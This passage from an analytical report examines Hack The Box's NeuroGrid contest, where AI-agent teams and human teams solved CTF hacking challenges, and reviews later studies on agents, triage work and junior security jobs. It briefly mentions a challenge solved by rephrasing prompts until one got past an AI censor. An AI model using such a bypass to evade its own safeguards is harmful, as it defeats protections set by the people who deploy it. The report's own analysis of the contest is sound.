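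The labels are also only a rough guide to how hard people found the challenges. Point values give some idea of this because they fall as more teams solve a challenge. In the human-only contest, diemoeve lists MirrorPort, a web challenge labelled easy, at the full 1,000 points, and KuroMind, a web challenge labelled hard, at 975, so more human teams had presumably solved KuroMind. In secure coding, diemoeve lists the very easy challenge at 975 points and the easy one at 925.

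### The dip at hard

Hack The Box calls the drop from 3.89 to 2.97 part of a "Difficulty Paradox" and takes it as evidence of a ceiling on what AI can do. Three challenges that no agent team solved, two hard and one medium, account for much of the drop.

The average ratio drops by 0.92 from medium to hard challenges, from 3.89 to 2.97. If the company counted unsolved challenges as zero, the drop is only 0.36 when they are excluded. The nine solved medium challenges, out of ten, then average 4.32, and the six solved hard challenges, out of eight, average 3.96.

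This calculation assumes ten medium challenges and eight hard ones. If the challenge missing from 0ca's list was hard, the averages become 4.38 and 3.82, and more of the drop remains. The calculation also assumes that Hack The Box included the zeros. If it left them out, the unsolved challenges can't explain any of the drop.

The failures were real and should count when measuring how agents did on hard challenges. But on the hard challenges that at least one agent team solved, agents had nearly the same relative advantage over human teams as on medium ones. The dip therefore comes from the challenges no agent solved, not from a gradual decline in that advantage as difficulty increased.

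The agents left two of the eight hard challenges and one of the ten medium ones unsolved, which is also a very small difference. If the three failures had fallen at random among those 18 challenges, at least two would have been on hard challenges about 41% of the time.

One more agent solve could have removed the dip for hard challenges. If just one human team solved Mantra, one of the two hard challenges that no agent solved, a single agent solve would have given it a ratio of 8, because the human field was eight times as large. The average for hard challenges would then have risen to 3.97, above the average for medium.

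The peak at medium is just as fragile. One of the ten medium challenges, bus-ticketing, had three human solvers, and each agent team that solved it added almost 0.27 to the medium average. If five agent teams solved it, the other nine medium challenges averaged 2.84, slightly below the average for hard challenges.

### What the three unsolved challenges demanded

0ca identifies the three challenges no agent solved as Gemsmith (pwn, medium), Mantra (pwn, hard) and The Bank That Breathed Numbers (blockchain, hard). It reports that the top human team solved all three.

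The bank challenge had three linked programs: a bank, a currency exchange and a shop. diemoeve, who solved it, had to find and exploit a flaw in each, because emptying the bank alone did not earn the flag. Two of the flaws were visible in the code. The third appeared only when a step ran out of its computing allowance at the right moment, with enough left for the rest of the program to finish. diemoeve found this too error-prone to work out on paper, and wrote small programs to test different settings and measure the results.

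A challenge like this is hard partly because partial solutions earn no credit. An agent with a 50% chance of finding and using each of the three flaws would have a one-in-eight chance of completing the challenge.

Much less is known about Gemsmith and Mantra. diemoeve wrote up only the two easier pwn challenges, and probably didn't solve the other two. One of the easier programs deliberately ran whatever short piece of code the player supplied, and the other accepted input without checking its length. A player could plan either attack from the program's code and carry it out with a well-known technique. Harder pwn challenges more often require the player to watch how memory changes as the program runs and adjust the attack.

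### Why the agents may have failed

0ca said models struggle with pwn because debuggers, the tools for watching a program's memory, fill the context with output. This is plausible for Gemsmith and Mantra, and if it is right, the weakness is at least as much in the harness as in the model. 0ca expected models to get better at extracting only the information they need. Hack The Box had offered a similar explanation for the one challenge that agents missed in AI vs Human.

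The explanation fits the bank challenge much less well, because diemoeve's measurements there produced only a few numbers per trial. An agent could have run the same kind of search. The agents may have failed because they didn't notice the third flaw or couldn't combine it with the other two.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe a "last 5% problem" that CAI met across its five contests. They say it tended to struggle with three kinds of challenge: those that need cultural or contextual knowledge, those deliberately obscured to frustrate automated analysis, and those with several stages and hidden dependencies. The bank challenge fits the third kind. However, they don't sort the NeuroGrid challenges into these kinds, and CAI missed 9% of the flags there, not 5%.

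Deliberate obscurity alone didn't stop agents at NeuroGrid. In the hard reversing challenge Codex of Failures, the program checked the player's input by making 28 operations fail on purpose and using their error codes. diemoeve had to work out which error each operation produced. 0ca's agent solved the challenge with GPT-5.1-Codex. It also solved a forensics challenge, labelled very easy, in which the evidence was a malicious script padded with meaningless variables.

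Another, simpler possibility is that too few agent teams took part to expect a solve. If Mantra had three human solvers, like the bus-ticketing challenge, about 0.3% of human-only teams solved it. At that rate, 120 agent teams would produce 0.4 solves on average, and none of them would solve it about 69% of the time. Even if agent teams were three times as likely as human teams to solve it, they would all fail about a third of the time.

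The number of human teams that solved each of the three is therefore the most important missing figure. If 50 of them solved Mantra, the agents' failure is striking. If only the winner did, it says almost nothing about whether agents were worse than people at that challenge. The bank challenge had at least two human solvers, diemoeve and the winning team. (diemoeve wasn't on the winning team, having left one forensics question unanswered.)

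The failures show that no entrant in November 2025 had an agent that could reliably solve these three challenges, but not how hard the agents tried. 0ca held back on hard challenges until late in the contest, and many weaker teams probably never reached them.

### Forensics at one end and secure coding at the other

Across all skill levels, agents did better than people in every domain. Hack The Box reports that the advantage ranged from 1.68 times in forensics to 5.15 times in secure coding, and was four to five times in AI and blockchain. It describes the domains with the largest advantages as systematic.

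Each domain had four challenges, so one unusual challenge carries a quarter of the weight in its domain's average. In secure coding, that challenge was the bus-ticketing system. Each agent team that solved it raised the challenge's ratio by about 2.7 and the domain's ratio by almost 0.7.

The four secure coding ratios average 5.15, so they add up to 20.6. The number of agent teams that solved the bus-ticketing challenge is unpublished, but it can't have been more than seven, because with eight that challenge's ratio alone would exceed 20.6. If it was five, the other three challenges averaged only 2.4, well below the overall 3.2. In that case, one fewer human team solving the bus-ticketing challenge would have raised the secure coding average from 5.15 to 6.8.

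So few people solved this challenge mainly because it demanded thoroughness. diemoeve describes four connected services, with a memory error in one, a registration flaw that let a visitor become an administrator, and wrong prices because different files used different values for the width of the map. An automatic checker also rejected any solution that left a fixed-size text buffer in the code, even one unrelated to the original error. An agent can search every file for a pattern without getting bored, so it could plausibly have a large advantage here, but one challenge with three human solvers is too little data to measure that advantage.

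Forensics is at the other end of the range, perhaps partly because of how its challenges were scored. It seems to have been the only domain with challenges that had more than one flag. diemoeve describes an easy challenge with six questions and a hard one with five. If each of those questions had its own flag and every other challenge had one, the contest total is exactly 45. CAI's results suggest that a challenge counted as solved only when a team had all of its flags, so one wrong answer could leave a challenge unsolved even if the team got the others right.

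The hard forensics challenge, Secret Meeting, shows the effect. It supplied a 2.1-gigabyte disk image and a 5-gigabyte copy of a computer's memory, and asked about a video meeting whose records the suspect had tried to erase. Two strong entrants, diemoeve and 0ca's agent, one from each contest, each answered four of the five questions, so neither would have counted as solving it. diemoeve could not recover the meeting's ID, which was encrypted. One possible way to recover it needed a Windows program that diemoeve couldn't get to run.

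Agents must have had a larger overall advantage in pwn than in forensics, even though pwn contained two of the three challenges that no agent solved. If Hack The Box counted those two as zero, the agents' advantage on the other two pwn challenges must have averaged at least 3.36 to keep the domain above 1.68. By the same reasoning, their advantage on the three blockchain challenges they solved must have averaged at least 5.3. Agents were not generally weak in the domains that contained the unsolved challenges.

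### Is creativity the explanation?

Hack The Box calls the supposed limit a "Creativity Moat", arguing that hard challenges demand "creative exploit chaining and novel reasoning". It says AI's lead nearly vanishes among elite performers in the creative domains, coding and reversing, and describes their ratios of 2.09 and 2.17 as "near-parity at the elite tier".

A ratio of 2.09 means agent teams solved the challenges at about twice the human rate, which isn't near-parity. It is also higher than 1.69, the average across all domains for the top 5% of teams. If the figures are for elite teams, as the report says, the best agents had a larger advantage in the creative domains than overall, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a lack of creativity limited them.

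The 2.09 and 2.17 may instead belong to all active teams. Elsewhere in the report, the company describes advantages "across all skill levels" that range from five times in structured tasks to "just 2x where improvisation matters most", and the lower figure matches these two numbers. The elite ratios could then be close to 1. That would fit Help Net Security's March article, which says the gap in coding and reversing narrowed to near-parity among elite performers. The article also says these domains had the smallest gaps, although the gap in forensics was smaller.

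This second reading is more likely, because the coding challenges were too easy to produce a twofold gap among top teams. If nearly all the top human teams solved three of the four, the ratios for those three could be little more than 1. The fourth ratio would then have to be about 5.4 for the average to be 2.09, which would mean that fewer than a fifth of the top human teams solved that challenge.

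But the second reading doesn't support the creativity explanation either, because elite teams in both contests could have equal coding results simply because they solved every coding challenge.

The coding challenges also don't look especially creative. diemoeve describes the very easy one as doubling a number a given number of times, and the easy one as checking whether a sequence is a shorter pattern repeated. The medium challenge was to find the longest rising subsequence in a list of numbers, a standard exercise in algorithm courses. The hard one, Blade Master, was to find the longest rising subsequence along any path through a branching network of up to 25,000 points.

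Blade Master needed some improvisation, as diemoeve's first versions were too slow or gave wrong answers. In large networks, the version that passed started from only about 200 well-chosen points, which usually finds the best path but isn't guaranteed to. Even so, BoxPwnr solved all four coding challenges in its first phase with a free model. This is hard to reconcile with Hack The Box's advice that structured exploitation will be automated first and that "creative coding does not" follow. 0ca's agents also solved all four reversing challenges, two of them with the free model.

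Agents were able to combine several flaws, which was the company's other example of creativity. In Ink Vaults, the hard challenge in the AI domain, the player had to make a database send a request to a protected service, so that the service would treat the request as coming from its own machine. 0ca solved this with GPT-5.1-Codex. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved KuroMind, which also required several linked steps. The three challenges that no agent solved were all outside coding and reversing, and one was in blockchain, which Hack The Box classes as systematic.

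The AI domain also fits poorly in the systematic group. Solving FuseJi Book, the challenge with the AI censor, meant trying different phrasings until one got past the censor. That is at least as close to improvisation as finding a rising subsequence, and an agent running Gemini 3 Pro did it.

#### How many people could do the work

For coding and reversing, a better explanation is that more people could solve those challenges. The points in diemoeve's write-ups roughly measure this, since challenges with more human solves were worth fewer points.

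| Domain | Very easy | Easy | Medium | Hard | Solved by 0ca's agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 875 | 875 | 900 | 975 | 4 of 4 |
| Reversing | 875 | 900 | 975 | 975 | 4 of 4 |
| Forensics | 900 | 975 | Not listed | 1,000 | 2 of 4, and most of a third |
| Secure coding | 975 | 925 | 975 and 1,000 | None | 4 of 4 |
| Cryptography | 975 | 975 | 975 | 1,000 | 3 of 4 |
| Web | 950 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 975 | 3 of 4 |
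| AI | 975 | 950 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Blockchain | 975 | 975 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3 of 4 |
| Pwn | 975 | 975 | Not listed | Not listed | 2 of 4 |

Coding has the lowest average value, at 906 points, followed by reversing at 931. Blockchain has the highest, at 988, and cryptography, web and AI are all at 981. Many entrants in a hacking contest can program, but far fewer have worked with blockchain contracts or attacked an MCP server. A model's training data covers all of these subjects, so the model may help most where the human teams know least. The ratio can also be higher where few human teams solve a challenge.

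This explanation is also incomplete, because forensics had higher point values than coding and reversing but the smallest advantage of all. The point values are themselves an imperfect measure, because diemoeve may have recorded some of them before the contest ended and the exact formula for reducing them is unknown.

#### Interaction with a running system

Agents may also struggle with a challenge because it requires a lot of interaction with a live system, rather than because it requires creativity. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) ran 12 combinations of agent and model on the 17 new challenges of a live university contest. Challenges that were difficult for people often weren't difficult for agents, and the reverse. Those that required intensive interaction with their environment were among the ones that agents found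 hard and people found manageable. Agents with good tools for interactive work did consistently better than those with restricted tools.

This fits Gemsmith and Mantra, if they required long debugger sessions, and the bank challenge's third flaw, which diemoeve found by experiment. But agents can handle some kinds of interaction. In SilentOracle, a medium reversing challenge, diemoeve sent guesses to a server one character at a time and used small differences in the replies to tell which were right. 0ca's agent solved this challenge in Claude Code. That interaction is easy to automate with a short script, whereas a debugging session often requires a new decision after each result.

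Tang and colleagues therefore offer a better starting point than creativity for explaining the three failures, because the amount and kind of interaction can be measured. Testing this explanation at NeuroGrid would require the transcripts of agents that failed to solve Gemsmith and Mantra, to see whether they ran out of context, misread the program's memory or never found the flaw.

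## What Hack The Box concluded about jobs and defence, and what the data support

Hack The Box based a staffing plan for corporate security departments on NeuroGrid's solve rates and speeds. It used a team's ranking in the contest as a guide to how AI would affect junior, mid-career and senior staff. Some of the advice is sensible, but most of the support for it comes from outside NeuroGrid.

### The three-tier plan

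Hack The Box divides security staff into three tiers, each with its own advice.

| Tier | Teams behind it | Claimed effect of AI | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early career | All active teams | More output without more skill | Make a person verify all AI-assisted output, keep hands-on practice, and teach security alongside directing agents |
| Mid career | Top 25% | The largest gain, on medium-difficulty tasks | Deploy AI here first, and use it for triage so that analysts can investigate harder cases |
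| Elite | Top 5% | More speed, little extra ability | Retain these people, give them AI assistants, and send them the hardest incidents |

Hack The Box warns of a "productivity illusion", in which junior staff look more capable because they solve more with AI, but may not know enough to check its answers or redirect it when it goes wrong. In the longer term, the company worries that AI will take over the routine work juniors learn from. Fewer of them would then become experts, leaving what it calls a "Missing Middle".

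Hack The Box is inconsistent about where it sees the danger. Its report mostly refers to entry-level tasks, but its press release points to medium-difficulty work, where staff develop judgement and where the company wants employers to deploy AI first. The report recommends using AI at this level to show analysts more varied cases faster, not to take over the work. This could help, but an employer that bought AI for a quick return would be tempted to let it take over anyway.

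In the plan, the company also expects attackers with AI to work at two to three times a security team's normal output. It tells employers to build that multiplier into their attack exercises and to allow less time to contain a break-in.

### Rankings are not career stages

The tiers are percentiles of the final ranking, and the company doesn't report what entrants did for a living. A student with a free weekend could reach the top 5%, well ahead of an experienced engineer who played for one evening and finished in the bottom half. The "early career" tier includes CAI and the human team that solved every challenge.

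Another problem with the mid-career claim is that few middling teams solved medium challenges. The peak advantage of 3.89 on those challenges comes from all active teams, not the top 25%. But by the estimate in the previous section, about 2% of human-only teams and 8% of agent teams solved a typical medium or hard challenge, so most of the solvers were probably in or near the company's elite tier. "Medium" is also just the organiser's label for a puzzle, and nobody has matched it to the tasks in a mid-career job.

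Researchers testing for a productivity illusion would need to give some novices AI for a few weeks, take it away, and compare them with novices who had practised without it. NeuroGrid lasted three days and had no skill test before or after. The company's evidence is that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower and often got stuck in loops. That shows wasted time, but it doesn't measure how much anyone learned, and a team stuck in a loop doesn't look productive. The main danger is that a convincing but wrong report can pass as finished work in an office. A CTF hides this danger because the platform rejects wrong flags.

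Security staff share the company's concern. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people who work in security operations centres, which monitor organisations' systems for attacks. Interviewees thought that analysts with limited knowledge trusted automated suggestions more than senior colleagues did. One expected skills to erode and asked how many people can still read a conventional map. Some argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, which is hard to reconcile with the common view that models help juniors most. These are opinions, and some date from early 2025, when models were much weaker. Thurner and colleagues propose testing them in an experiment with junior and senior analysts, with and without AI.

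The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes a 2023 Microsoft trial with 149 novice analysts, in which an AI assistant made them about 26% faster and 7% more accurate. Microsoft was testing its own product, and nobody has replicated the result. The reported measures also don't show how well the novices would have done afterwards without the assistant.

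### Puzzles and alerts

Hack The Box says the agents' solve rates on very easy and easy challenges put entry-level tasks "at risk of automation today". But the company also describes the challenges as offensive security problems, and junior analysts mostly do defensive work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts* lists typical duties such as monitoring networks, investigating breaches, maintaining firewalls, writing reports and helping computer users. It also lists checking systems for vulnerabilities, so NeuroGrid is relevant to a small part of the job.

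Many analysts start with alert triage, which means deciding whether an alert from a detection system is harmless or needs further investigation. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, studied this work for 14 months at a university where most of the analysts were students. Two of the researchers worked regular shifts. For a typical alert, an analyst looked up the outside address in threat databases, searched the logs for the internal machine that had contacted it, and then traced that machine to its owner. Analysts spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs.

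The final decision often depended on local knowledge. The researchers built an agent that gathered the evidence and drafted a report, and analysts used it on 108 real tickets. The agent marked 40 as uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved Cloudflare tunnels, a type of connection that looks odd in isolation but is ordinary on a network where students run their own devices. The analysts knew this, but the agent's tools didn't provide that information.

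CTF challenges also differ from alerts in that every challenge has a flag to find, while most alerts don't come from a real attack. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes a load of tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction are confirmed break-ins. An agent that keeps digging until it finds something does well in a CTF but could raise many false alarms in triage. NeuroGrid's forensics challenges were probably the closest to triage work, and agents had their smallest advantage in that domain.

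Direct tests suggest that the company may still be right about automation. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested whether models could tell real attacks from false alarms. On one set, GPT-5 identified 96% of the attacks and all the false alarms, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught every attack and dismissed 46 of 50 false alarms. On another set, Claude caught four of five attacks and dismissed 27 of 30 false alarms, and newer models are stronger than either of these.

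These scores are less impressive than they look because real attacks are rare. If a company gets 10,000 alerts a day and ten are real, a model that dismisses 92% of false alarms, as Claude did on the first set, would leave about 800 of them for people to check alongside the ten real attacks. A model that catches 96% of attacks, as GPT-5 did, would miss one every two or three days. Still, a queue that is 90% shorter would change the job enormously, so triage looks highly automatable, with people checking what remains. This supports Hack The Box's claim much better than a solve rate on easy puzzles does.

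At the university, Banstola and colleagues estimate that the agent saved its heaviest users 30–50% of their time per ticket. The figure is rough because it relies on analysts' own estimates of how long the work took by hand, and because the analysts chose which tickets to give the agent.

### How self-selection could produce a gap

The NeuroGrid comparison controlled only for the challenges, although Hack The Box and Help Net Security both call it "controlled". Entrants chose which contest to enter, and the two groups probably differed in skill, motive and budget.

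An invented example shows how much this could matter. In it, 200 of 1,000 players are strong and solve ten challenges each, the other 800 are casual and solve one each, and agents don't affect anyone's score. The AI contest attracts 100 players, half of them strong, because people who can set up an agent tend to know more about computers.

| Contest | Strong players | Casual players | Average solves |
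|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 50 | 50 | 5.5 |
| Human-only | 150 | 750 | 2.5 |

The AI contest's average is 2.2 times as high, although the agents were useless.

Self-selection can also hide a real benefit. Suppose agents double the score of anyone who uses them, but strong players prefer to solve challenges themselves, so only five of them join 95 casual players in the AI contest. The average score is then 2.9 in the AI contest and 2.95 in the human-only contest, and the agents again appear useless.

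Random assignment would fix this. If the organiser drew 100 of the 1,000 players by lot and gave them agents, about 20 would be strong. If the agents were useless, both groups would average about 2.8. The draw might include 15 or 25 strong players instead, but statisticians can calculate how large such chance differences are likely to be, which they can't do when people choose whether to use agents. Motive, money and free time would also balance out on average. The organiser would need to offer both groups the same prizes and count everyone's results, including those of people whose agents never worked.

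A design requiring fewer resources would let each team use its agent on a random half of the 36 challenges, then compare the team's results with and without it. Random assignment is also possible with defensive work. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) compared analysts sorting suspicious emails with and without a Microsoft agent. Those with the agent identified up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Bono works for Microsoft, so this is another vendor's test of its own product.

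Self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap between AI-agent teams and human-only teams at NeuroGrid. In the first phase of 0ca's run, 0ca did little more than launch an agent on a free model, and the agent solved eight challenges. Human-only teams that solved at least one challenge averaged about six. 0ca's skill went into building the harness, but the transcripts show that the model solved the challenges. Agents almost certainly raised output, though by how much is unknown.

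The best argument for NeuroGrid is that nobody else had anything like it. More than a thousand active teams worked on new challenges in a live contest. A randomised trial of that size would be expensive, and volunteers in a laboratory might not try as hard as competitors. NeuroGrid is therefore good evidence of what agent teams and human teams could do in November 2025. But according to its foreword, the report is meant to help employers compare AI with "the teams you employ today", and for that they need to know what an agent would add to a given group of people.

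Hack The Box accepts this reasoning for a later contest. In its August 2026 brief, it notes that agents were common among the leading teams but adds that the association "does not prove that agents caused stronger performance", a caution that also applies to NeuroGrid.

### Junior security jobs in 2026

Official statistics show that security employment is still growing, but they contain little information about juniors. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of information security analysts in the United States will rise by 21% between 2025 and 2035, from 192,900 to 233,400, compared with 3% for all occupations. However, in *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace, and warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress is much faster. Given how quickly AI has improved, the projection is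 weak evidence against the company's forecast.

In Britain, growth in cyber security jobs has slowed. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Cyber Security Sectoral Analysis 2026* (2026) estimates that employment at firms selling security products and services rose by 3%, the lowest rate since the series began in 2018, while revenue rose by 11%. The number of jobs at service firms barely changed, after growing by 14% the year before. Even the 3% may be too high, because the researchers also got better at finding firms and may have counted some existing jobs as new.

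We would expect this if AI let firms do more with fewer people, but the data are too early to attribute it to agents. Most of the accounts behind the estimate cover the financial year to March 2025, the month of AI vs Human. The study also doesn't report junior staff separately or isolate the effect of AI.

More recent data come from job advertisements. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year* (2026) reports figures for the G7 countries from a consortium founded by Cisco. In the six months to March 2026, postings with a senior title grew by 65%. Those with a junior title grew by 5.9%, after falling by 0.6% in the previous six months. However, only 0.7% of security postings had a junior title and 6.7% a senior one. Most entry-level jobs are presumably advertised under plain titles such as "SOC analyst", which made up 12% of postings.

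In surveys, people in the field tend to share the company's view. ISC2 surveyed 856 professionals who use AI at work for *Rethinking AI Impact on Cybersecurity Roles* (2026), and 56% said AI had reduced the need for entry-level positions over the past year. Only 12% said it had increased the need, although 53% thought AI was creating new types of entry-level role. ISC2 sells professional certifications, and its survey recorded respondents' impressions rather than the number of vacancies.

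The SANS Institute, a training company, surveyed the industry too. SC Media's *AI-related job cuts mostly hit entry-level roles, as AI skills become essential* (2026) reports that SANS leaders said AI was mostly reducing junior jobs. But Help Net Security's *AI can't fix cybersecurity's hiring problem* (2026) reports from the same survey that relatively few organisations had cut staff because of AI. Both can be true if cuts are still uncommon and fall mainly on juniors. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Hiring for the AI Era*, one recruiter says that AI has shifted demand towards new skills without necessarily reducing vacancies, while another describes a "staggering" number of layoffs.

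Even a clear fall in junior hiring would not by itself show that AI caused it. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) notes a dispute over whether such falls across the economy come from AI or from wider economic conditions. Overall, the evidence suggests that AI is making it somewhat harder to get a first job in security, but it doesn't show a collapse in junior hiring.

### Will there be enough experts later?

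The pipeline argument holds only if juniors learn important skills from routine work, AI takes over that work, and employers fail to replace the lost practice. The NeuroGrid results are relevant only to whether AI can do the work, and only indirectly.

It isn't obvious how much juniors learn from routine work. If much of a shift is copying values between browser tabs, an agent that did the copying could let a junior judge more cases per hour. But someone who has never gathered the evidence may not notice when some of it is missing. Of ISC2's respondents, 37% said AI had reduced hands-on learning at their workplace and 36% said it had not.

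In Banstola and colleagues' study at a university, the researchers gave the agent only to analysts whom managers judged to be experienced, to reduce the risk that users would miss its mistakes. These analysts had all worked there for at least six months. New analysts therefore still learned to do triage by hand. Hack The Box cites DXC, an IT services company that has more than 1,200 AI agents doing first-level analyst work and has trained its first-level analysts for second-level jobs. This is good for the current staff, but the example doesn't show where the next group of second-level analysts will come from.

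Software engineering may be further along the same path. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) reports that leading South Korean technology companies have stopped open recruitment of juniors, and that only 4.4% of IT postings in the country were entry-level. It leaves open how much of the decline in junior hiring is due to AI. A shortage of senior people would take years to appear in either field, so the argument is still a forecast, though a plausible one.

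Hack The Box's main remedy is more training, which it sells. It recommends AI-assisted training for juniors, training in AI for everyone, and "real-world challenge training" for experts. It also paid for content promoting the report on the news site iTnews. The advice may still be right, but NeuroGrid didn't test any training, and an employer should want evidence that a particular course improves performance at work.

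### Planning for faster attackers

The advice to prepare for faster attacks is sound, but NeuroGrid's results can't show how much faster they will be. Its challenges had no defenders, and solve times partly reflect how many copies of an agent a team could run. An attacker in a real network has to find a way in, avoid notice and work out what is worth stealing.

Hack The Box cites more relevant evidence from the security company CrowdStrike, which measures how long criminals take to reach a second machine after breaking into the first. The average has fallen to 29 minutes, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. Attackers have also begun to hand whole operations to AI, as in a ransomware case from July 2026 described in Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity*.

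A security team would learn more by running a realistic attack on its own systems and timing how long the team takes to notice and contain it than by dividing CrowdStrike's 29 minutes by the elite teams' speed advantage of 4.1. The resulting target of about seven minutes would be meaningless, because some of the attackers in CrowdStrike's data probably used AI already, and puzzle-solving speed doesn't translate directly into speed inside a network.

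## Later studies and contests with agents and people in 2026

Hack The Box based its staffing plan on the assumption that agents work best when skilled people direct them. NeuroGrid couldn't test this because nobody recorded how much the people in the AI contest did. In February 2026, Tang and colleagues published a study that came closer to testing it. They ran agents without human help on the challenges from a live student contest and logged how the students used an AI assistant.

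### Students and agents on the same new challenges

The contest ran for 24 hours on a university campus and had 17 new challenges. Easy challenges were worth 300 points, medium ones 500 and hard ones 1,000, for a possible total of 7,700. Of the 95 participants, 41 joined the study. Most of these were undergraduates, and 17 had never played in a CTF. The researchers gave the study participants CTFriend, a chat assistant that offered three Claude models but left the players to submit the flags. The comparison therefore differs from NeuroGrid's, because many of the people had the same models as the agents.

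Tang and colleagues paired those three models with four harnesses: Claude Code, two academic harnesses built for CTFs, and one from a top team in NeuroGrid's AI contest. They don't name the team, whose developers ran the harness themselves. Each agent had up to three attempts at a challenge, with a spending limit on each attempt.

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
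|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroGrid team's agent | 4,900 | 4,300 | 1,100 |
| Claude Code | 4,600 | 3,500 (calculated) | 1,100 |
| NYU agent | 3,000 (calculated) | 1,400 (calculated) | 1,100 |
| Cybench agent | 900 | 600 | 300 |

The calculated scores come from the number of challenges solved at each difficulty. (The study's appendix gives the NYU agent a best score of 4,300, but five easy solves, one medium and one hard are worth only 3,000.)

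With Sonnet 4.5, the NeuroGrid team's agent would have come second, and Claude Code would have tied with a human team for third. The NeuroGrid team's agent solved 12 challenges, while the average human team solved about four. Nobody solved three of the five challenges it failed, and only one human team solved each of the other two.

A student contest draws a weaker field than NeuroGrid did, so this result doesn't show that the agent is as good as the best people. But nobody encouraged the agent when it gave up or chose its next model for it, as 0ca had done. Sonnet 4.5 was already available during NeuroGrid, so some of the direction people gave their agents there may have been unnecessary.

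The study puts the agent's running time at about four hours, or a fifth of the human teams' time, and its cost at about $95. The time comparison overstates the agent's speed advantage. Its average times per challenge add up to nearly 15 hours across all 17, so the four hours seem to leave out most of the time it spent on challenges it never solved. The human teams' time also includes a night.

In Tang and colleagues' results, the harness mattered about as much as the model, although they conclude that the model sets the ceiling on performance. Every harness did badly with Haiku, but Sonnet 4.5 scored between 900 and 4,900 points depending on the harness. The two academic harnesses restricted the model to custom commands or a fixed set of tools, while the other two let it run ordinary commands and install whatever it needed. Claude Code's scores are slightly inflated because the researchers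 wrote six versions of its prompt and reported the best one.

#### Adding a person

The developers of the NeuroGrid agent then went back to the five challenges it had failed, with a person watching, and solved two of them. This raised the score to 5,700, enough for first place.

One of the two was a reversing challenge built around a program with a graphical window. The agent's machine had no display, and the agent had used up its budget trying to run the program. A person with reversing experience told it to read the code instead and supplied a list of common passwords that a firewall had blocked. The person later suggested looking more widely through the code, and the agent worked out the rest.

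This is decent evidence that a small amount of help can make a large difference, but the developers also gave the agent extra attempts. They didn't retry the same five challenges without a person, so some of the gain could have come from the extra attempts. Two of the obstacles, the missing display and the firewall, were faults in the agent's environment that its owners could have fixed before the contest.

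#### Does interaction hold agents back?

The study's comparison by category is wrong because Tang and colleagues added up the gaps between agents and humans on separate challenges instead of averaging them. They report that agents' solve rate in reversing was 10.47 percentage points below the human rate, but the average gap across the three challenges was 3.5 points. In forensics, they report that agents led by 44.76 points, but the average lead was about 11.

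In web challenges, which the study singles out for their heavy interaction with a live system, agents averaged about 14 points higher than people. Four of the 12 agent set-ups solved one of the two web challenges, compared with about two of 43 human teams. This weakens the case that interaction with a running system held agents back at NeuroGrid. However, the two academic harnesses did not solve either web challenge with any model, so the problem with interaction may lie mostly in the tools an agent has.

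### How experts and novices used the assistant

Before the contest, 80% of the students in the study expected to work with AI by trial and error, and about 60% expected to refine answers together with it. In practice, they most often pasted in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". When the assistant suggested a command, players usually replied with its output within 23 seconds, and they almost never rejected a command after reading it. Experts behaved the same way. Hack The Box wants a person to verify all AI-assisted work by junior staff. These students mostly didn't verify theirs, although many had said beforehand that they preferred to understand a command before running it.

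Players with a lot of AI experience succeeded in 62% of the tasks whose outcome was known, compared with 27% for those with little. Experts and novices also told the model different things. The challenges' author, who reviewed some of the logs, found that strong players shared their theories and the relevant results so far. One high-scoring team told the assistant that a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose. Weaker players pasted in output with little explanation, and some repeatedly submitted the same challenge in the hope of a better answer, which Tang and colleagues compare to playing a slot machine.

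About 91% of the model's refusals occurred in the logs of players with little AI experience, one of whom had asked for a target's social security number.

Early in the 24 hours, high-scoring teams handed over whole challenges, presumably to collect the easy points. They then divided the harder ones into smaller tasks. Low-scoring teams began with specific questions and gradually handed over more.

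The study suggests that skill with AI can partly make up for a lack of hacking knowledge. Of the players who had little CTF knowledge but a lot of AI experience, 64% reached intermediate or high scores. Of those who had neither, 85% solved at most one challenge. However, the researchers measured AI experience by how many security challenges a player had already solved with AI. Solving those challenges is also hacking practice, so the measure doesn't cleanly separate the two skills. Only three players knew hacking but not AI.

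A few novices used the assistant to learn. One kept asking it for explanations, applied them to later tasks, and came second among the players with no experience. Nobody tested these players afterwards without AI, so the study doesn't show how much they retained.

The students came away expecting less of AI. They complained of bad reasoning and code that didn't work, and only 44% still planned to use it for security. Yet the best agents did far better with the same models, so the students themselves were often the bottleneck. This fits poorly with the view that human direction is what makes agents useful. It fits better with a narrower view, that expert direction helps but poor direction is worse than none.

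### Is the jeopardy format a solved game?

If an unaided agent can come second in a contest, a high rank no longer proves that a person can hack. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues made this argument in December 2025, after CAI's win at NeuroGrid. They think the jeopardy format now rewards computing power and the ability to run around the clock, because its challenges have fixed solutions. They want organisers to use old jeopardy challenges only to check new AI systems, and to judge both people and AI in attack/defence contests, where opponents keep changing the problem.

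They also imagine two security professionals, one who spends 10,000 hours on CTFs and another who spends 100 hours on them before moving on to research and defensive design. The first wins the contests, but the second is more useful. This may well be true, but it doesn't depend on the existence of AI agents.

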